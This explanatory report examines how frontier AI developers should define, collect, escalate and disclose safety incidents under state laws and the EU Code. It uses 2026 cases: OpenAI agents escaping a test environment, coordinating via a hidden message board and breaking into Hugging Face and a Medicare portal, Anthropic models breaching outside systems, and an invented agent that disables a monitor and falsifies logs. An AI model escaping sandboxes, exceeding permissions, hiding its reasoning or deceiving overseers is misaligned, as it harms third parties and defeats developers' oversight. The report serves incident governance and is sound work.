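In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that OpenAI may have had no duty under the state laws to report the incident.

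Nobody was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, which rules out the three categories that depend on harm. That leaves the deception category, and an event must meet every part of it. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. This might count as deceiving the developer, or the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task. The public accounts from July didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and OpenAI and outside investigators published their own reports only in August.

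The exception for evaluations arguably doesn't cover this behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to elicit attacks inside a controlled environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, didn't plan for an attack on a real company.

They regard the last part, materially increased catastrophic risk, as the hardest to satisfy. One break-in with little damage falls far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. But the law's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and the agents did something like both on a small scale. A regulator could reasonably argue that this demonstrated increased risk, but a company's lawyers could just as reasonably reply that the law requires an increase in the risk of mass harm and that one break-in is poor evidence of it.

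The other incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 probably fit the category even less well. Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. A model that reaches a real server because its testers left a connection open hasn't necessarily deceived anybody. Without evidence of concealment, such an event would fall outside all four categories, however serious it was for the server's owner.

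There are decent arguments for a narrow definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider duty may burden both companies and the authorities that read their reports, particularly if somebody has to review each report by hand. A small agency could miss an important report among hundreds about failed log-ins. Fines also make a vague definition risky. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the duty covered anything "concerning", a company might be fined for an honest difference of judgement. It might also search its records less thoroughly to avoid finding incidents it would have to report.

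Arnold and Llerena object that a duty limited to mass harm or death mostly produces reports of events that the authorities would hear about anyway. The deception category avoids that problem, but a company often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has increased, until after the investigation that the report is supposed to start. Arnold and Llerena would extend the duty to events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology or cyberattacks, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. To limit the burden, they suggest that companies send a simple notice first and the details later, report less urgent events periodically, and combine some reports anonymously.

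The case for a wider definition seems stronger, at least for the first notice. A form that needs a date, a reason and a short description takes little work to complete, and a narrow duty fits poorly with the purpose of SB 53. In the law's findings, the California Legislature justified incident reports as a way for the government to respond when dangerous new capabilities emerge. An autonomous break-in at a real company is good evidence of such a capability. The argument is weaker for long reports that explain root causes, because they take staff away from repairs. New York may eventually settle part of the question without a new statute, because its law allows the new office to consider additional reporting requirements.

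### Four invented events

The four events below show how the regimes differ. All four involve the same developer and a model above the compute thresholds.

| Event | California, New York, Illinois | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| **Test break-in.** During a cyber evaluation, a model logs in to a real company's server and reads files. It doesn't hide this, and nobody is hurt. | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable within 5 days |
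| **Stolen weights.** An intruder copies the model's weights from a contractor's machine. There is no known harm. | Not reportable | Reportable within 5 days |
| **False log.** A coding agent in everyday internal use stops a monitor and writes false entries so that the monitor appears to be running. | Possibly reportable, as deception | Probably not reportable |
| **Wrong dose.** A hospital in Lyon uses a product built on the model, which miscalculates a dose, and a patient dies. | Probably not reportable | Reportable within 10 days |

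The test break-in resembles the incident at Hugging Face but shows no sign of concealment, so the states' deception category doesn't cover it. The Code does cover cyberattacks, which AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists with the theft of model weights among the major cybersecurity breaches that count as serious incidents. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the reporting deadline as five days. But the developer has to decide whether reading some files was "serious", and it may dispute that the Act applies if it hasn't yet released the model in Europe.

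All three states exclude the theft of the weights until somebody dies or is injured, although many people would consider it the worst of the four events because the thief can now run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. If a death or injury follows a year later, the theft becomes reportable in California, and the 15 days presumably start when the developer discovers the connection. So the register has to keep events that don't qualify today.

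The false log is the only one of the four with a good chance of qualifying in the American states. The agent deceived its developer and disabled monitoring, and it did both outside any test. Whether this also demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk depends on what the agent did while monitoring was disabled. The false log caused none of the harms listed in the EU rules. But if a serious incident followed, the developer's report might have to mention the log, because act legal lists near-miss data among the patterns a provider should report when they may be connected to the incident.

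The patient's death meets the EU definition because the model led to it, even if indirectly. Under the state laws, one death is far below the threshold of 50, and an arithmetic mistake hardly counts as a loss of control. The firm that built the hospital product may need to file its own report once the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply to it, so two companies could report the same death to different authorities.

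A developer that wrote its internal definition from SB 53 alone would collect one of these events, and one that used only the European rules would collect the other three. These cases are meant to expose differences, so they exaggerate the gap. A catastrophe that killed a hundred people would qualify under every regime. Still, the practical course is to collect events under one wide definition and have the central office classify each one under every regime, recording a reason for each answer. Researchers then need to recognise only that an event might qualify, without having to interpret "materially increased catastrophic risk".

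### Choices that the law leaves open

A wide definition needs limits as well, or each unit will set its own. Near misses are the hardest case. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the EU AI Act and the OECD count only harm that has happened. Mature high-risk industries monitor near misses routinely, but no widely adopted system does so for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

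"Near miss" is too vague to work as an instruction, since almost any error might have caused harm in other circumstances. A better rule specifies an action, such as "Report any run in which a model sent a command to a system outside the test that it had no permission to use, whether or not the command worked." A researcher can check this against a transcript without guessing what might have happened. Failed attempts can have shorter entries in the register than successful ones, to keep the extra work tolerable.

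Whether to cover internal use is easier to decide, because the states have more or less settled it. Their reporting mechanisms must include whether an incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model, which implies that internal events count. Large developers must also send the states summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An event like the false log could affect both the incident report and the quarterly summary, so the people who write the summary should be able to read the incident register.

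A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past $10^{26}$ operations, but a frontier model is defined as one that "was trained" with more than that. Under a literal reading, an incident that occurs when a new model has used only $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations may not involve a frontier model yet. This gap matters less in practice, because models usually learn to act on computer systems during reinforcement learning, and by then a very large model will often have passed the threshold. A company can avoid the question by covering every training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

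The states' exception for adversarial tests applies only to deception, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". It doesn't cover an injury that results from a red-team exercise, and it doesn't clearly cover deception that turns up unexpectedly in a test of biology or programming.

Before each red-team test, the team writes down which behaviours it is trying to elicit, which systems the model may touch and what would count as a surprise. If the model then does something outside that description, the team reports it. Writing the description beforehand takes little effort, and it matters because everybody involved will later be tempted to say that the test was looking for exactly what happened, which a second reader can't easily disprove. It also keeps the register manageable, because the thousands of provocations a red team plans don't all become incidents.

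### One incident or many

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in 2026, which came from seven evaluation runs. Both numbers are correct, because a company can count by run, by target (the organisation or system affected) or by cause. The totals can differ widely. For example, a fault might leave a test environment connected to the internet, and in 60 of the runs that follow, the model might send commands to machines belonging to five companies. That would be 60 incidents by run, five by target and one by cause.

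The choice can decide whether an event qualifies. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars "arising from a single incident". If one fault causes a model to do $400 million of damage at each of three banks, a company that counts by cause has one incident with $1.2 billion in damage, while a company that counts by target has three incidents that are each below the limit. None of the three state laws defines a single incident. A regulator would probably object to splitting up the damage this way, but the company should settle its rule before any damage occurs, when it has nothing to gain from either answer.

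The same ambiguity affects the largest public figure for incidents. On 26 September 2026 Axios, an American news outlet, published "Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents", which relied on unnamed sources. A total of 30,000 could mean 30,000 unrelated failures, which would be alarming evidence about the models. It could also mean three faults that each affected all 10,000 runs of a large evaluation, which would mainly show that three environments needed repair. Companies that are still "probing" incidents also haven't decided how many of them are real. The figure suggests that developers have a great many events to classify, but it can't be compared with Anthropic's four, and it gives little idea of how often models misbehave.

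If a register records the smallest unit, the office doesn't have to choose only one unit to report. Each run gets its own line, with fields for its target and cause, so the office can count runs, targets and causes and publish the three totals together. In the example, it would report 60 runs, five affected companies and one fault.

The three counts also have different uses. The developer needs the list of targets to warn the five companies, and the list of causes to plan repairs. Deadlines depend on when the developer learned of the first qualifying run. If runs are grouped by cause too early, a team that has already reported the faulty environment may treat the next run as a repeat and file nothing, even though the model has reached a sixth company that nobody has warned. The cause field should therefore stay provisional until somebody has investigated, and every new target should get its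 own entry immediately.

### Building the list of units

The scope also includes a list of reporting units, which has to extend beyond the company's own offices because the duty to report under the state laws covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", wherever it happens. All three laws exclude an outside evaluator's access from their definition of deployment, but the duty to report incidents doesn't depend on deployment. An event on an evaluator's machine therefore counts if it involves the developer's model and meets the criteria.

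It is safer to start the list of teams that work with the models from records that other departments keep for their own purposes. Payment records, for example, will include a contractor the finance department is still paying, even if nobody remembers what the contractor does. The usual method is to ask senior managers, who will remember the large teams but forget a pilot project that ended in February.

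A company can list its teams from its payroll records, which show each employee's cost centre. The records should cover everyone who worked there at any time in the reporting period, so that a team dissolved halfway through is still listed. Subsidiaries often run separate payrolls, so the company first has to identify them from its legal register of entities.

The organisation can use contracts and invoices to list the suppliers that build environments, label data, test models or rent out chips. But some partners never send an invoice, such as a government institute that tests a model for free or a university group that receives free access under a two-page letter. These partners appear only in signed agreements, which the legal department may have to look for under several headings, such as research, procurement and security. Each agreement should also show whether the partner may subcontract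 the work, because any subcontractor would need its own place on the list.

A company's list of cloud accounts shows where people ran computing work. Every account has somebody who pays for it, and usually a named owner, though that person may have left. The list doesn't include contractors' accounts. It also leaves out machines in the company's own buildings, which are recorded in the hardware inventory.

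Model-access logs are the most useful of the four sources because they record contact with the model itself. They list every account or access key that sent the model a request, including requests to unreleased versions. They can reveal, for example, a sales team that was demonstrating an unreleased model to customers, which the other three sources would not connect with incidents. But the logs don't record how a downloaded copy of the model is used. If an evaluator downloads the weights to its own cluster, the log shows only the download, so the company needs to make a unit responsible for what each copy does.

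The office then matches the four sources to one another. Suppose payroll and the register of entities give 34 teams, and the contracts give 11 outside parties. The office can trace 57 of the company's 61 cloud accounts and all but 19 of its 1,400 access keys to those 45 units. The matching is valuable because it exposes the remaining four accounts and 19 keys. Some will be old test accounts that nobody uses. Others may lead to a unit that was missing from both lists, perhaps a consultant whom a team paid with a company credit card. The office assigns each leftover account or key to a unit or records why it is out of scope.

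There may be millions of customers and firms building products on the model, and the developer can't demand a signed return from each. The Code instead requires developers to give users, downstream firms and other third parties a clear channel for reporting incidents, and to monitor news, research papers and incident databases, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. The list therefore includes the internal teams that receive this information: customer support, the press office and whoever reads the databases. Without these entries, a hospital's email about a patient's death could sit in a support queue until the ten-day deadline has passed.

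The finished list records each unit's identifier, a named person responsible for it, a deputy, the models it can use, and the dates it joined and left. The office fixes a version for each reporting period but keeps adding to the list when finance approves a new supplier or security issues a key to an unknown account. Small units and those that seem unlikely to have incidents stay on the list. A team that only runs a model on spreadsheets can file a nil return in a few minutes. If the office removed that team because it assumed nothing could happen there, nobody would be checking for incidents.

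## Collecting and escalating reports from the units

Once the central office has a list of reporting units, it has to choose how they will report. It also has to make sure that a warning that looks minor inside one unit reaches somebody who can stop a test or call an outside company.

### Five ways to collect

The method that takes the least staff time is a form that every unit fills in each month or quarter. If 40 units each spend an hour a month on it, the total is 480 hours a year, about a quarter of one person's working time. But even with a monthly form, an event on 2 July isn't reported until early August, long after a 72-hour deadline. People who fill in a form from memory also tend to leave out events they didn't consider incidents at the time.

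A shared incident register is faster, because anybody in a unit can open an entry the same day and the central office can read it immediately. It misses events that nobody enters, and the central office can't tell a unit with no events from one that never logs in. Staff also need training to write useful entries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, kept a database of errors in which half of the reports gave the same cause, "inappropriate use of displayed data". According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013), this description didn't always identify the actual problem, such as fatigue or poor training.

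Automatic alerts work at night and don't depend on anybody's willingness to report, but they miss whatever their designers didn't anticipate and cover only the systems where somebody has installed them. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for its customers, warns that its monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and that a flag means only that somebody should review the agent's actions. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may also be getting weaker. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI evaluated GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, it found a substantial decline in how much that reasoning could reveal about misbehaviour. Alerts mainly take up the time of the people who check them.

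An open channel lets any employee report anything odd, including problems that forms and monitors don't cover. It misses events that employees consider normal, or that each of them assumes a colleague has already reported. Somebody has to answer every message, since people who hear nothing back will probably stop reporting.

Protected disclosure is for people who fear the consequences of reporting, or whose manager is the problem. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) offers ways to report anonymously, forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith, and restricts the information to those with a legitimate need to know. This confidentiality encourages reports but can also keep them out of the official count. The FAA has a voluntary programme in which air traffic controllers can report safety problems without punishment. More than 60 per cent of the 21,462 eligible staff had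 filed at least one report, according to a statement from the controllers' union in ATC Network's *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety*. Yet about half of the events in these reports were missing from the FAA's main database, so facility managers didn't know about them. When the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General recommended adding them to the official count, the FAA cited legal concerns but didn't explain them.

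An AI developer can avoid some of this by agreeing in advance which facts from a protected report may be entered in the register. The date, the model and the affected system are usually enough to start an inquiry. In a team of four, even those facts may identify the person who made the report, so the office may have to find the event again in the logs and use them as the source for the register entry.

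Most developers will need several of these methods. The form then works best as a monthly check on the others, where the main question is whether anything happened that isn't in the register.

### Nil returns and silent units

Health authorities solved part of this problem long ago. In countries that watch for polio, clinics send in a regular count of children with sudden paralysis even when the count is zero. Epidemiologists call this zero reporting, and it lets officials calculate what share of the clinics they have heard from:

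$$\text{completeness of returns} = \frac{\text{returns received}}{\text{returns expected}}$$

Suppose an AI developer has 40 reporting units and 36 of them reply. Thirty send nil returns, and the other six list 18 qualifying events between them. The completeness of returns is $36/40 = 90$ per cent.

The share of qualifying events in the final report may be quite different from the share of units that replied. If the four silent units averaged half an event each, like the rest, the office has 18 of 20 events, which is also 90 per cent. But if one of the four is the team that tests models on cyberattacks, and it had 12 events while the other three had none, the office has only 18 of 30, or 60 per cent. Both calculations optimistically assume that the 36 units that replied found all their events.

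Weighting each unit by its activity gives the office some idea of which case it is in. If the company's models made a million runs that month and the four silent units account for 350,000 of them, the returns cover 65 per cent of the runs, which is a better warning than the 90 per cent.

It also matters whether the same units fail to reply each month. If 36 of the 40 units reply each month, the office receives 432 of 480 returns over the year. If a different four fail to reply each time, each unit misses about one month and can make up for it in a late return. If the same four never reply, the annual total is the same, but the office knows nothing about a tenth of the company's units.

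A nil-return form with a single "nothing to report" button makes it easy to file without checking, so the form should ask who checked, which records they looked at and for which dates. The office can then compare the answers with other evidence. If a unit files a nil return for a month in which the security monitor raised three alerts on its machines, the office should ask the unit to explain the discrepancy. If a unit doesn't reply, the office calls the named person and then the deputy. If that fails, the final report should name the units still missing. Otherwise, if 30 units filed nil returns and four didn't reply, a regulator could think all 34 had nothing to report.

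### When air traffic controllers got automatic detection

New ways of collecting reports usually raise the number of reported incidents, and it is hard to know how much of the rise comes from more incidents happening. American air traffic control is an example. The FAA recorded an "operational error" when a controller's actions caused two aircraft to come closer than the required minimum distance. Nearly 300 of its terminal facilities, which handle aircraft near airports, had relied solely on controllers to report their own errors. The FAA then added a voluntary reporting programme and an automatic system that detects when aircraft are too close.

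Reported errors rose 53 per cent, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal year 2010. The FAA attributed most of the increase to better reporting. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General partly disagreed. The centres that guide aircraft at high altitude had used automatic detection for years, yet their errors had also risen 39 per cent, from 353 to 489. Better detection was unlikely to explain that rise, so the auditors concluded that some of the increase was real.

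A further 147 errors, 23 per cent of the increase, came from a change of definition. Southern California's approach control had a waiver that let aircraft landing at the same time fly closer together than normal. When a safety office revoked the waiver in 2010, landings that had been routine were then counted as errors. The facility's count rose from 33 to 189, but without those landings it would have been 42.

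These figures allow a rough test of the FAA's explanation. Outside the high-altitude centres, errors rose from 881 to 1,398. Without the 147 reclassified landings, the rise is to 1,251, or 42 per cent, close to the 39 per cent rise at the centres. So new detection and reporting may have added much less than the FAA believed. The comparison is imperfect, because controllers at the centres may also have been reporting more, and the FAA had become stricter about how pilots repeat instructions back. But it suggests that attributing a rise in reported errors to better reporting can be as mistaken as attributing it to worsening safety.

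The count for 2011 was 1,895, almost the same as the year before. It left out 157 events at Charlotte's airport that FAA officials had reclassified as non-events. With those events included, the count would have risen by about 9 per cent.

An AI developer that switches on a new monitor will face the same confusion unless it prepares. It can run the new monitor over transcripts from before the change, so that both periods are measured the same way. It can also keep some units on the old method for a few months, as happened by accident with the high-altitude centres. Whenever a definition changes, the office should count one period under both definitions and publish both totals.

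### OpenAI's warnings from May to July 2026

Collecting a report does little good if nobody acts on it. OpenAI's staff and monitors detected unusual behaviour by its agents several times before those agents broke into Hugging Face.

In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs began using an internal store of software packages as a message board, leaving notes there for one another. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first message to 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. The agents kept using the board through June.

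On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation and found that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' heavy traffic made the store unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the store offline, rebuilt it and told the software's maker about the flaw. When cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

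Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which connected the two cases.

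Fifty-five days passed between the first sighting and the discovery of the link. People at OpenAI saw the board in May and again in June, but nobody connected the sightings. The team in May saw agents behaving oddly, and the responders in July found a compromised server and repaired it. Each group may have thought it had dealt with its own problem.

The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend, because the responders already knew about both the board and the evaluation behind it. They may have reasoned that a test of cyberattacks is supposed to produce attacks. If so, they treated the event as normal, as the hospitals did with known complications. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But hindsight also makes these warnings look clearer than they were, since the staff were presumably also handling alerts that turned out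 to be harmless.

OpenAI has since changed its procedure. When its monitors raise a severe alert, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Under this rule, somebody would have had to justify continuing the run on 27 June, rather than stopping it. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could hardly have called the alert a false positive. However, OpenAI describes the rule as part of its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and the June alert came from a network security tool, so the rule would need to cover both kinds of alert.

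OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible but limited evidence, because the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident. An earlier alert would not have been enough either, since the security team had an alert two weeks before the break-in and the evaluation continued.

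### OpenAI's disclosure process

Public disclosure comes after internal escalation, and until September 2026 OpenAI had no written criteria for disclosing misbehaviour that fell short of a security breach. Early that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* gives the company's explanation that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The legal position was also unclear. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories in the EU's Code.

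On 16 September the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then review it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, they assess what happened, what is still unknown, whether it affected anybody outside the company and whether to make it public. They put each case on one of three tracks:

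| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Those that need little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Those that need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, particularly those involving third parties | No fixed date |

Hürriyet Daily News reports that an incident can qualify for disclosure under the framework even if it caused no harm and isn't part of a wider pattern. The state laws are narrower and would exclude most such incidents. An employee who disagrees with the reviewers' decision not to disclose an incident can take it to OpenAI's senior leadership. That route might have helped whoever saw the message board in May, although it covers decisions about disclosure, not about stopping a run.

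The six reports all concern training or evaluation. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe them:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore developers' messages into 27 summaries of its own work.
- Models in training for GPT-5.6 Sol, a slightly older model, tried to hide mistakes and invented missing data.
- A model looked for other people's access keys in public code, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones.
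- Models uploaded files to public websites so that they could cite them or search for matching images.
- Models used the package store as a message board across separate training samples.
- Agents working together shared a workbook through public file-hosting sites, although their instructions allowed only local files.

OpenAI said that the six reports were not a comprehensive account of the cases it knew about and did not show how often models misbehave, so their number can't be used to estimate either. OpenAI also describes the behaviour as observed in the past six months, yet the earliest case dates from October 2025. Its staff may have found that case months later, or the description may be imprecise. A report that gave both the date of the event and the date of discovery would resolve this.

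The framework's main weakness is that its third track, which covers the most serious cases, has no deadline. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that OpenAI would have placed the Hugging Face incident there. These cases can reasonably take longer, because publishing a flaw in another company's system before that company has fixed it could invite further attacks. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, which would help if it became routine.

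It also matters when the two deadlines start. If the six days run from when a reviewer assigns a case to a track, a flag could wait in a queue for weeks without the company missing either deadline. The company can prevent this by setting a time limit for the first review, perhaps two business days, and publishing the date of the flag. It should also let contractors and outside evaluators flag cases, because much of the relevant work happens on their machines.

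The framework is voluntary. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company acted because the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure has limits and that expanding the existing laws would be more durable. The wiki episode supports his view, because the company itself had decided to keep it private.

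### Whose knowledge starts the clock

A break-in at an Australian government website shows how much depends on when a company "knows" something. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the public statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI has said it found no evidence that the agent read patients' records.

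Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed the break-in. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of old runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at a public inbox for security tips. The agency's staff first saw the email about 35 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in on 19 September.

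Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the delay as 84 days because it combines the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email. In either country's time, the delay was 83 days. The extra day doesn't matter in this case, but a company with a 72-hour deadline and offices on two continents could easily make the same mistake.

For the first 54 of the 83 days, the break-in was apparently just a stored run that nobody had examined. For at least the last 29, OpenAI's security team knew about it but the portal's owner did not. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained this second delay to an Australian inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and agreed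 that the agency might never have discovered the break-in without the email.

If a five-day deadline had applied, as in the EU's Code for serious cybersecurity breaches, whether OpenAI met it would have depended on whose knowledge counted. The notice would have been due by 17 August at the latest if the five days ran from the security team's record, but OpenAI might have been on time in September if they ran from when lawyers or executives were satisfied with the facts.

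Waiting until the later date spares an agency from wasting a lot of time on unconfirmed suspicions, since early findings are often wrong, but it also delays the agency's own investigation. Services Australia's specialists took four days to confirm the flaw after they read the email, and they could not start until OpenAI had written. Kwon himself told the inquiry that it is better to inform people even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now intends to notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates.

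The clock could also start before the security team records the event. Suppose software searching old transcripts flags a break-in on 1 August, but nobody reads the flag until 9 August. An unread flag is hardly knowledge in the ordinary sense, but without a limit on how long flags can go unread, a company could delay its deadlines by hiring fewer people to read them. A reasonable internal rule would start the clock when any employee or contractor first sees evidence that an event might qualify, and require someone to read each serious flag within a day.

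This rule makes a junior researcher's glance at a transcript legally significant, which could discourage people from looking. But counting only senior leaders' knowledge seems worse, because the company would gain time whenever staff failed to tell them. In the Hugging Face case, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board in early July, about six weeks after a team first saw it. A clock based on their knowledge would have given the company more time to report because staff had failed to escalate.

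A company also needs to know that its message has reached somebody. Email is a poor way to report a break-in if it goes to an inbox that also receives hoaxes and that staff check only once a day. The central office should keep a list of direct contacts at regulators and national cybersecurity agencies, and should not consider a notice complete until someone there has acknowledged it.

### What goes in a register entry

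Someone who wasn't there must be able to understand the event from the entry and check the company's decision. This example entry is for the Medicare break-in. The dates and facts are public, and the rest shows what a company would fill in.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier, unit and run | A permanent number, the team running the evaluation, and the run's number |
| Time of the event | 18 June 2026, between about 18:00 and 19:00 UTC |
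| First noticed, and by whom | By 12 August, by the security team, in a review of old runs |
| System affected, and its owner | Medicare Statistics Reporting Service; Services Australia |
| What the evidence shows | The agent read public and non-public files and created a small test file |
| What is still unknown | Whether it reached anything else |
| Location of the evidence | Transcript and network logs, with automatic deletion switched off |
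| Who knows outside the company | Services Australia: email sent 9 September, 16:42 UTC; read 11 September, 04:12 UTC |
| Related entries | Other runs in which agents reached government websites |
| Decision, reason, name and date | One line for each law, and one for public disclosure |

Using UTC, the international reference time, throughout avoids the 84-day mistake. The field for the first sighting should never change, even if the company later decides that the real discovery came at another time. If somebody corrects any other field, the register should keep the old version.

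Reports are more useful when they separate what a person saw from what the person thinks it means. "Agents are leaving messages in the package store" is an observation, and "normal for a cyber test" is an interpretation. If an entry contains only the interpretation, a later reader can't tell that it describes the same message board as an entry from the month before.

Having the central office classify events also guards against units misclassifying them to keep their counts low. At the FAA's Dallas/Fort Worth approach control, managers recorded controllers' errors as pilots' mistakes or as non-events to lower the facility's total. The FAA later moved investigations from the facilities to three regional offices, but managers at 15 of the 25 facilities that auditors visited doubted whether those offices had enough staff or local knowledge. A central office at an AI developer would have the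 same difficulty with an unfamiliar test environment, so it should be able to call somebody in the unit who can explain the test but can't close the entry.

### Escalating weak signals

A weak signal is an observation that probably doesn't qualify by itself, such as a file that nobody can explain or an agent asking another agent for help. OpenAI is writing triggers for some of these into its response plan, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. A developer could start with five rules:

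1. If a model may have acted outside the systems it was allowed to use, the team running the test can't close the alert alone.
2. A second signal about the same system reopens the first, and both go to the head of incident response.
3. Behaviour that fits no existing category goes to the central office for that reason.
4. A repair doesn't close an entry until somebody has recorded what else the model touched.
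5. When an outside organisation announces a break-in, the office searches the register and recent network logs for its name.

The second rule would have escalated the message board to the head of incident response on 27 June if somebody had recorded the sighting in May. The fourth might have delayed the restart on 7 July. The fifth could have led OpenAI to examine its own agents on 16 July, because they had been contacting Hugging Face since May. Leaders who knew everything might still have let the run continue, so the break-in may not have been avoidable.

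A common objection is that low thresholds give reviewers too many reports to read carefully. Air traffic control nearly had this problem. The FAA had 16 investigators and expected 600 to 900 additional reports a day once it reviewed all the data from its automatic system. Even if every investigator worked every day, each would have had 38 to 56 reports a day, with roughly 9 to 13 minutes for each. The FAA limited the work by investigating only cases in which the aircraft had kept less than 70 per cent of the required distance. Facility officials objected that some cases above such a limit were dangerous too, for example when only a cockpit collision-avoidance system had kept two aircraft apart.

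The objection is right about rules that send every signal to a senior person. How well the second-signal rule copes depends on how common the signals are. If each system gets $\lambda$ weak signals a month on average, and they arrive at random, the chance that a given system gets at least two is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda}(1 + \lambda)$$

With 100 systems and 20 signals a month, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and each system has a 1.8 per cent chance of triggering the rule, so the rule would escalate about two systems a month. With 200 signals, $\lambda$ is 2 and the chance is 59 per cent. The head of incident response would get messages about roughly 59 of the 100 systems every month and would soon ignore them. The rule would then need a narrower condition, such as two signals of the same kind, or a signal from each of two different teams.

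Recording a signal can take little effort even when investigating it takes a lot. A researcher can write a two-line entry in a couple of minutes, and software can group entries that name the same system, so the threshold for recording can be much lower than the threshold for waking somebody up. Pausing a run loses computing time, so that decision should depend on the possible harm. If the model can reach only its own test files, the risk of a false alarm may justify waiting until morning. If it may have reached somebody else's server, the run should stop while people find out, even if that loses a few hours of computing.

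## Searching the records for events nobody reported

Units can report only what somebody noticed. In the spring of 2026 neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew that some of their test machines could reach the internet, so the break-ins that followed would have gone unreported even with a good form or register. But the transcripts were archived, and a developer can search an archive months after the event. It can also estimate how many events the search missed, though this is harder.

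### Anthropic's two scans

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Anthropic began reviewing its own cyber evaluations on 23 July and stopped running them the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents in six runs. The review covered 141,006 runs in which internet access seemed possible. Anthropic notified its partner and the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

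Anthropic explains in a later post that it had an AI agent search the transcripts because there were a great many of them and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was to investigate the incidents.

When Anthropic scanned the missed set, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system during an evaluation from the same partner. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model made its task impossible to complete and then tried to abandon it, but a flaw in the test set-up prevented this. The transcript had been in the archive for at least six months.

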